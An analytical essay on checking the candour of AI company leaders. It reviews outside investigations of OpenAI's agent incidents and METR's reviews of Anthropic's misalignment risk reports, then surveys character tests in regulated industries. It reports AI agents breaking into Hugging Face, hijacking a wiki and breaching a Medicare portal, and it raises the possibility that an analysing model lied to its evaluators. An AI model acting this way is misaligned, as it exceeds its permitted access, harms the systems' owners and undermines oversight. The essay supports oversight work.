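On 4 December Nvidia notified the SEC that its quarterly report would be late. *Nvidia delays 10-Q, admits management failings as scrutiny over Huang mounts* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that senior management "failed to report their relationships as required" by its conflict-of-interest policy. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) adds that the board's investigation had grown to cover Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees, the conduct of a former sales chief, and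 possible breaches of export controls.

The filing is much better evidence than the press release because it went to a regulator and damaged the company that filed it. The passage AsiaOne quotes does not name Huang, and the investigators have not yet reported. Huang told senators that he had learned of the suspicions about the Megaspeed executive only from the media and did not believe he had given her sensitive information. PBS News (December 2026) reports that he apologised for falling short of company standards.

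Both of Nvidia's statements could be true, since Huang may have been frank in November about things he should have reported earlier. But if the directors knew about those failures when they praised his candour, they left out something investors needed to know.

Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive before the investigation into his firing had finished. The investigators therefore answered to directors who had staked their own reputations on him. A board that wants people to believe its inquiry should keep an interim chief executive in place until the inquiry ends, although waiting can be expensive.

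### Six days at OpenAI

Outside evaluators mostly test claims about AI systems. Their findings bear on a leader's honesty only if the leader made or approved those claims, or decided what the evaluators could see.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The terms are unusually clear because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets them out. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

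The best sign of OpenAI's candour is how the researchers' access grew. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, a method that could miss relevant agents. After the researchers raised questions and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. To check how complete their collection was, the researchers took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the author of each one among the transcripts. They concluded that they had the agents responsible for well over 95% of the message traffic. The test was imperfect because the messages also came from OpenAI, but it would have made the worst transcripts hard to hide.

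The scope was much less satisfactory, because OpenAI chose the dates and questions and excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing another incident. The researchers also did not check OpenAI's account of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published that 37-page account on the same day as the researchers' 91-page report. The researchers could therefore establish a lot about what the agents did, but very little about what managers knew.

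OpenAI could also remove confidential information. It allowed the researchers to publish only thirty word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report to the company had more than a hundred. METR states at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Without that statement, readers could not tell how much the missing material mattered.

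METR also admits that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions. Still, a group that depends on invitations has good reason to be polite, so its reports will probably be too gentle more often than too harsh.

The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. The researchers did not catch the model lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had.

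OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the two groups' work informed the company's own analysis, and that it also engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Nolan reports that critics thought METR had received too little time and access. OpenAI has since said it remains committed to outside evaluators. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that it has also called for outsiders to investigate why such incidents happen. Those investigations would have to include decisions made by managers.

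### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models several times. In March, METR (2026) assessed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and then a revised version, and METR reviewed both. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

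Anthropic published a longer risk report in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the 186-page report covers three dangers, including misalignment in high-stakes settings, where AI that acts against people's intentions could do great harm. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi describes several faults that Anthropic disclosed in the report, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. These admissions are good evidence of candour because few outsiders could have discovered the faults.

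On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

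Anthropic had also withheld from the public version some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, because a detailed account of what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it. It also let METR see them, which suggests it wasn't trying to conceal the weakness from everyone. METR could then warn readers that the withheld evidence was worse than the published evidence without revealing any of it. More evaluators should give such warnings when they can't publish what they have seen.

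METR agreed with Anthropic's main claim but disputed how well Anthropic had supported it. According to Nolan, Anthropic had said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. If it does, they will be able to check its monitoring directly. The October review is weak evidence about Amodei's own integrity. It would be stronger evidence if he had seen the withheld examples and then praised the monitoring in public.

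A company that lets outside evaluators in gives critics more material than one that keeps them out. Outsiders could easily conclude that the more closed company is safer or more honest, when it has only had less scrutiny. Examining several companies at once reduces this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and included a similar statement about redactions for all four.

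### How long OpenAI took to tell people

When a company is slow to disclose an incident, the delay before its staff understand what happened mostly reflects on their competence. Any further delay reflects on the company's candour, but it counts against a leader only from the day the leader found out.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in quickly once it understood what had happened. By its own account, it noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July, on 20 July connected this with the break-in, and on 21 July announced it, about a week after the break-in ended. However, staff had seen warning signs in late May and again in late June, when those on call advised that the tests did not need to stop. After more trouble in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

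OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the significance of these signs at the time. That is believable, because warnings often get lost inside large companies, but a company whose leaders had ignored the signs would have reason to say the same. Messages from those weeks would show who knew what. METR and Redwood could not determine whether OpenAI's account was true, because OpenAI had excluded its own response from their questions.

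*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greg Casar and 28 colleagues in Congress also wrote to OpenAI in August, asking how it had monitored its agents during testing. OpenAI's reported failure to mention the two employees' warnings looks worse given such a direct question, unless the people who wrote its reply didn't know about the warnings.

The longest known delay in disclosure concerns a German wiki site that OpenAI's agents hijacked. OpenAI reportedly knew for months and disclosed the hijacking only after independent researchers had made it public. Those who knew can't blame the delay on ignorance, but "OpenAI knew" could mean that one engineer had seen an alert or that Altman had been fully briefed, and these would have very different implications for his honesty. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards, but the lack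 of them doesn't explain the delay, because it was obvious without a written standard that the people who run the site would want to know.

The Australian case is harder to interpret. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

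We can't tell from those dates when anyone at OpenAI found out. NPR reported in October that the company had been reviewing its agents' activities over recent months and notifying the organisations affected. Staff may therefore have discovered the breach shortly before they reported it, in which case the main failure was in monitoring. If they had known since June, it was a serious failure of candour towards a government. The date of the first internal alert would largely settle which happened, and Australian officials should ask for it.

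If Altman reassured anyone about OpenAI's control of its agents after learning of one of these incidents but before OpenAI disclosed it, that would be strong evidence of dishonesty.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before those standards are final. Because the accord's commitments are voluntary, a company that missed the December deadline would break its commitment but not necessarily the law.

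Nvidia's recent troubles show what an ordinary audit can miss. The accounting firm PwC had reported on the effectiveness of the company's internal controls as of 25 January, but Nvidia now says nobody should rely on that report, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia's conflict-of-interest policy required managers to report their own relationships. An auditor can confirm that such a policy exists and that everyone has signed it without discovering that a manager has failed to report a relationship.

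Similarly, an auditor who checked only an AI company's safeguards could not tell whether its leader had been candid about them. To find out, the auditor could list the leader's statements about safety to the public, the board and governments, choose a sample, and check what the leader had read or heard before making each one. Suppose 10 of 200 statements were misleading. A random sample of 30 would have about an 81% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance could be zero if the company picked the sample.

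This would take access that METR and Redwood did not have at OpenAI. The auditor would need dated incident logs, executives' briefings and messages, board papers and complaints from staff. Employees would need to be free to talk without a manager present, and former employees would need written permission to speak despite any agreement they had signed.

The chief executive should not be able to hire or dismiss the auditor. Independent directors could have that power instead, though this would be a weak safeguard at SpaceX, where Musk can replace any director. The company could be allowed to remove trade secrets from the published report but not to change its conclusions, and the auditor could tell readers whether the removed material would make them more or less worried.

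Even an auditor with all these powers often could not prove that a false statement was a lie. But the auditor could publish the date the leader received evidence contradicting it, which outsiders seldom learn.

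## Character tests that regulators already use

In some industries, the government decides whether particular people are honest enough to run a company or own a large part of it, and can bar those who are not. British regulators call this a fit and proper test. Banks, nuclear plants, broadcasters and casinos all face some version of it, and their experience is the best available guide to how a test for AI leaders might work.

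### British banks

Anyone who wants to run a British bank needs approval under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. The regulators, chiefly the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, consider a candidate's honesty, competence and finances. They can approve a candidate only if they are satisfied that the person is fit and proper, so doubt counts against the applicant. To ban someone already approved, however, a regulator has to prove its case, and the person can take it to an independent tribunal.

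Who bears the burden of proof can decide the result. In the earlier worked example, the chance of deception was 43%, so a regulator who had to prove deception would fail. But a leader who had to prove honesty by clear and convincing evidence, as casino owners in New Jersey must, would also fail, because a 57% chance of honesty is only a little better than even.

A bank's new chief executive also needs references, which are much franker than most employers' references. Under the FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references*, the bank must try to get one from everyone who has employed the candidate in the past six years. A financial firm asked for a reference must disclose everything it knows that it reasonably considers relevant to the candidate's fitness, with no time limit for serious misconduct. For up to six years after the person left, the firm must generally tell the new employer if it learns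 something that would have changed the reference.

The rules forbid firms from signing any agreement that limits what they can disclose in a reference, and a firm that signs one anyway must still disclose the information. The FCA's *SUP 10C.16 References and accurate information* applies the same principle to what firms tell the regulator, and warns that withholding relevant information may be a crime. But these rules only require employers to disclose information about people who have left, so they don't help former staff who want to speak about a boss who stayed, which OpenAI's exit papers prevented.

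The accused employee gets some protection. References should rest on documented fact, and the employee should normally have had a chance to answer any allegation. Under FCA guidance updated in April 2026, a firm may include suspected misconduct even if the employee resigned before the investigation ended, but only if it has done enough to verify it.

A reference of this kind might have settled the dispute over whether Y Combinator pushed Altman out, which Toner claimed and Paul Graham denied. If a similar rule had covered both AI companies and investment firms when Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, Y Combinator would have had to give its account in writing, with a legal duty to take care that it was accurate. The rule would need to cover investment firms because the FCA accepts that employers outside finance may refuse to cooperate. References would reveal much less about Zuckerberg,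 who has run his own company since he was a student.

Few candidates fail the British test. In 2023/24 the FCA approved more than 6,000 applications for senior manager posts, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA reports on secondary objective progress* (2024). About 500 others, under 8% of the total, were withdrawn, rejected or refused, but the report does not give separate figures for each outcome. The FCA's *Theme 1* notes that withdrawal is more common than formal refusal in its authorisation work generally. Some applicants presumably withdraw because officials have hinted at a refusal, and others because the job fell through.

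A low failure rate could mean that banks have stopped proposing dishonest candidates, or that dishonest candidates pass easily. The FCA publishes service measures of how quickly it decides, but nobody seems to have measured how many of the people it approved turned out to be honest.

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, is the best-known person to have been banned under these rules. In 2018 the regulators fined him about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, but left him in charge of the bank. In 2019 he approved a letter from Barclays to the FCA about his links with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the letter, the two men had not had a close relationship, and their last contact was well before Staley joined Barclays in 2015. The FCA decided in 2023 to fine him and ban him from senior posts. Staley denied misleading anyone and appealed. In June 2025,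 more than three years after he had left Barclays, the tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine.

The FCA had to show that Staley had at least recklessly let two misleading statements go to his regulator, and emails could prove that. It did not have to prove that he was generally dishonest.

Britain is now cutting back on prior approval. The FCA expects a further phase of reform to significantly reduce the number of roles that need it, if Parliament passes the legislation. For some posts, firms would assess candidates themselves and only notify the regulator, according to Financial Institutions News' *Treasury, PRA and FCA confirm SMCR changes*. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* presents the package as a way to reduce burdens on firms. Anyone proposing a similar regime for AI would have to explain why it justifies burdens that the British government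 wants to reduce.

### American nuclear plants

The US Atomic Energy Act lets a regulator ask about an applicant's character before licensing a nuclear plant. The applicant has the burden of proof. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a hearing on whether Houston Lighting & Power had the competence and character to run the South Texas Project, a plant it was building. The judges asked all sides what "character" meant.

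The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Memorandum on Standards for Evaluating Managerial Competence and Corporate Character* (1981) argues that only traits with a rational connection to running a nuclear plant should count, such as truthfulness, reliability and a willingness to follow the rules. Truthfulness matters because the Commission can't inspect everything and depends on what companies report. The concealment itself is therefore often more important than what the company concealed. A company can lose its licence over a false statement in its application even if it did not know the statement was false.

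Outsiders depend on AI companies in much the same way, except that nobody can revoke an AI company's licence for a false report. In 1984, with some hearings still to come, the licensing board found "no basis at this time" to conclude that the Houston company lacked the necessary character, so the company could still get a licence. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission decision quotes this finding. The plant began operating in 1988.

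The Commission's most thorough examination of character followed the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the Unit 2 reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Unit 1 was undamaged but stayed shut for six years. The Christian Science Monitor attributed this to doubts about the owner, General Public Utilities (GPU), rather than about the reactor. Two senior operators cheated in licensing exams after the accident. GPU's subsidiary Metropolitan Edison, which had run the plant, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six others over falsified leak tests at Unit 2.

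The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order CLI-85-09* (1985) let Three Mile Island Unit 1 restart after more than 155 days of hearings. The Commission judged the company running the plant by its candour, truthfulness, obedience to the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. It looked for a pattern in the company's conduct, including whether the company had corrected its mistakes, rather than considering each act in isolation.

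The company passed largely because different people were now running it. GPU had set up a new subsidiary to operate the plant, and eight of the subsidiary's twelve senior employees had joined the group after the accident. The Commission found no persuasive evidence that anyone in charge of the subsidiary had personally done wrong. It also required the company to keep three outside directors on a safety committee with its own staff. Former Unit 2 operators and several of their managers could not hold responsible posts at Unit 1 without the Commission's approval.

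The Commission allowed the restart before the licensing board had ruled on whether GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, had been honest in a message he sent a congressman about the accident. The message's accuracy was in dispute, but Dieckamp maintained that he had believed it. The Commission went ahead because it did not think the answer affected whether the plant could run safely, so the honesty of the person at the top was not its main concern.

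The case also showed that long official hearings on character can miss evidence that an opponent's lawyers find during discovery. The Commission's staff later concluded that they would probably have found that Metropolitan Edison failed the test if they had known about its pattern of conduct at the time. Several of the later questions about the company's integrity arose from the records of a private lawsuit between GPU and the reactor's manufacturer.

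Regulators do refuse licences, though the examples in the staff memorandum mostly involve small firms. In 1964, for instance, Hamlin Testing Laboratories was refused renewal of its licence to use radioactive material after it made false statements in its application and repeatedly broke the rules.

### American broadcasters

The law on broadcasting licences also mentions character, but for many years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had no written policy on what that meant, and its decisions were sometimes inconsistent. Judge Garland (2000), in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, describes how the agency tried to fix this. In 1986 it announced that it would consider breaches of its own rules and only three other kinds of misconduct: fraudulent statements to government agencies, crimes of dishonesty, and breaches of competition law connected with broadcasting.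 It would normally wait for a court or another official body to rule on conduct outside its own field, but it made an exception for acts that "shock the conscience".

A short list makes decisions predictable, but the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this one excluded even murder if the crime had nothing to do with the FCC. That year the agency agreed that its policy had been too narrow and made every felony relevant. The FCC also considers how serious, recent and frequent the misconduct was, and whether the person has reformed, so a conviction does not automatically lead to refusal.

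The FCC revoked the licences of Michael Rice's radio stations after a court convicted him of 12 felonies for sexually abusing children. His companies had falsely told the FCC that he no longer had any part in managing the stations. On appeal, in *Contemporary Media*, they conceded that the finding of deliberate deception, if upheld, would alone justify the revocation. Four people who had known Rice for years vouched for his character, but the hearing judge gave their statements no weight because only one mentioned the convictions and none showed any knowledge of the details. Anyone weighing testimonials for an AI leader could likewise check whether the people giving them know what the accusations are.

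Large companies can also lose licences on character grounds. According to Mikva in *RKO General, Inc*, the FCC refused to renew RKO's television licence in Boston because the company lacked the necessary character. In 1981, after the Boston dispute had lasted more than a decade, the appeals court upheld that refusal solely because RKO had not been candid with the FCC. It sent the decisions on RKO's stations in Los Angeles and New York back to the agency. Such outcomes are unusual, and the FCC punishes most simple violations with fines, according to Broadcast Law Blog.

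### Casinos

New Jersey's casino law is the strictest of the four regimes. A casino company's directors, senior executives and main shareholders must each prove their good character, honesty and integrity by clear and convincing evidence. Investigators examine their tax returns, bank records and business associates, and the applicants pay for the investigation.

The state has used this law against people who controlled a casino company. In 1980 its regulators found that Clifford Perlman, the chairman of Caesars World, and his brother Stuart had not proved their good character, because of business dealings with associates of organised crime. The brothers fought the decision in court and largely lost. Caesars got its licence on condition that they left, and it bought their shares. The regulators were thus able to remove the people who controlled the company without closing it. American nuclear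 and broadcasting regulators have seldom tried to remove a controlling owner in this way.

Casino regulators have also missed allegations against people they licensed. Nevada had licensed Steve Wynn for decades when, in 2018, journalists reported allegations of sexual misconduct against him, which he denies. Massachusetts regulators found that executives of his company had concealed allegations from them, and in 2019 fined the company $35 million but let it keep its licence. There seems to be no good study of whether people who pass the casino, nuclear or broadcasting tests are more honest than those who would have held the posts without a test.

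### Who checks AI leaders now?

No American, British or EU law makes people prove their honesty before they can run a frontier AI company. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act regulate what companies do, not who leads them.

Some leaders face personal checks for other reasons. SpaceX's satellites need FCC licences, and the character provision covers all station licences, so the FCC could already consider parts of Musk's record. Companies that do classified work for the US government must have a senior manager with a security clearance, and Musk has said that he holds one. Clearance investigators look into foreign contacts, debts, drug use and lies on the application form, and officials resolve doubts in favour of national security. But these checks mainly test whether someone can be trusted with secrets, and the findings are private, so a clearance is weak evidence that someone is candid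 with the public. Courts can also bar people who have committed securities fraud from running listed companies.

Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Both proposals focused on companies and their systems rather than the honesty of the people in charge. If anyone has drafted a bill to test AI leaders' honesty, it has attracted little attention.

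### Designing a test for AI leaders

Political misuse is the most serious danger, and the FCC recently gave an example. In April 2026 it ordered eight television stations owned by ABC to apply early for licence renewal, during a row over a joke by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel that had offended President Trump. The renewals were not due to begin until at least 2028 (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The FCC cited the company's diversity practices. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said that broadcasters get free use of the airwaves and must operate in the public interest in return (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*).

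On 25 November a federal judge blocked the review, ruling that ABC was likely to prove the FCC had retaliated against it for its programmes. "This is not a close case," she wrote. The FCC replied that the ruling "is wrong on the facts and wrong on the law" (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*).

Although the review was not a character ruling, a government could easily use a character test for AI leaders in the same way, against a chief executive who had criticised the president or refused a military contract. A right of appeal would help, as it helped ABC, but ABC was under threat for seven months first. Having members from both parties did not stop the FCC. A government could also misuse the test to favour a leader. Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, so Trump's appointees might find it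 hard to call him unfit.

Narrow criteria give better protection, because "the public interest" and "good character" can mean almost anything. In a 1957 case about admitting lawyers, the Supreme Court warned that a qualification as vague as good character could be "a dangerous instrument" for arbitrary and discriminatory refusals. The FCC's 1986 list avoids most of that danger, but it would probably disqualify none of the five AI leaders on their public records. No court has decided whether Altman misled his board. A judge did find that Musk had recklessly made a false statement, but Musk made it to investors, not a government agency, and the case was not criminal. A test that everyone passes would also let leaders claim that the government had found them honest.

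As a middle course, the regulator could hold its own hearings, but only on a few defined questions. One might be whether a leader had knowingly or recklessly misled a regulator, a legislature, the company's directors or its safety reviewers about a serious danger. That question would cover Murati's allegation about the safety review, and Altman could respond with his own evidence.

Leaders would also have to make formal statements to the regulator, and these might be the most useful part of the regime. Staley, RKO and Rice's companies all got into trouble over what they told their regulators or failed to tell them. Past misconduct is only a modest guide to future honesty, and officials are poor at predicting it, but they are much better at comparing a signed statement with the documents.

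A regulator can decide whether someone lied in a particular letter without statistics, but the small number of AI leaders may limit what it can learn from experience. The British register listed around 62,000 approved senior managers in 2023/24, whereas about five people lead the frontier AI companies. A rule written for so few people can also easily end up targeting one of them. Extending it to directors, controlling shareholders and heads of safety would cover perhaps a hundred people, which is still too few for good statistics.

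The objection that some leaders are too important to refuse is harder to answer. In 2021 a royal commission in the Australian state of Victoria found the operator of Melbourne's casino unfit to hold its licence, but recommended keeping the casino open under a special manager with wide powers, because closing it would hurt the state's economy and many innocent people. The operator reformed and kept its licence. Frontier AI companies matter far more to their governments than a casino does, and refusing a leader might give an advantage to a less careful rival. If regulators removed a popular chief executive, employees might also leave, as 747 at OpenAI threatened to do in 2023.

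Leaders already in their jobs would be the hardest cases. When Britain introduced its regime in 2016, most existing senior managers moved into it without a new assessment. An AI law could also let existing leaders stay without one, but require each to sign a statement about past incidents and investigations. Anyone who lied in the statement could later be removed.

Regulators could also impose conditions instead of refusing a licence. They could require outside directors with their own staff, as at Three Mile Island, or require someone else to sign the company's safety reports. At OpenAI or Anthropic, a regulator could, as a last resort, make a licence depend on the board appointing a new chief executive. That would not work at SpaceX, where Musk could leave his post and still choose the directors. There, the regulator would need a power like New Jersey's to make him sell shares or hand his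 votes to an independent trustee.
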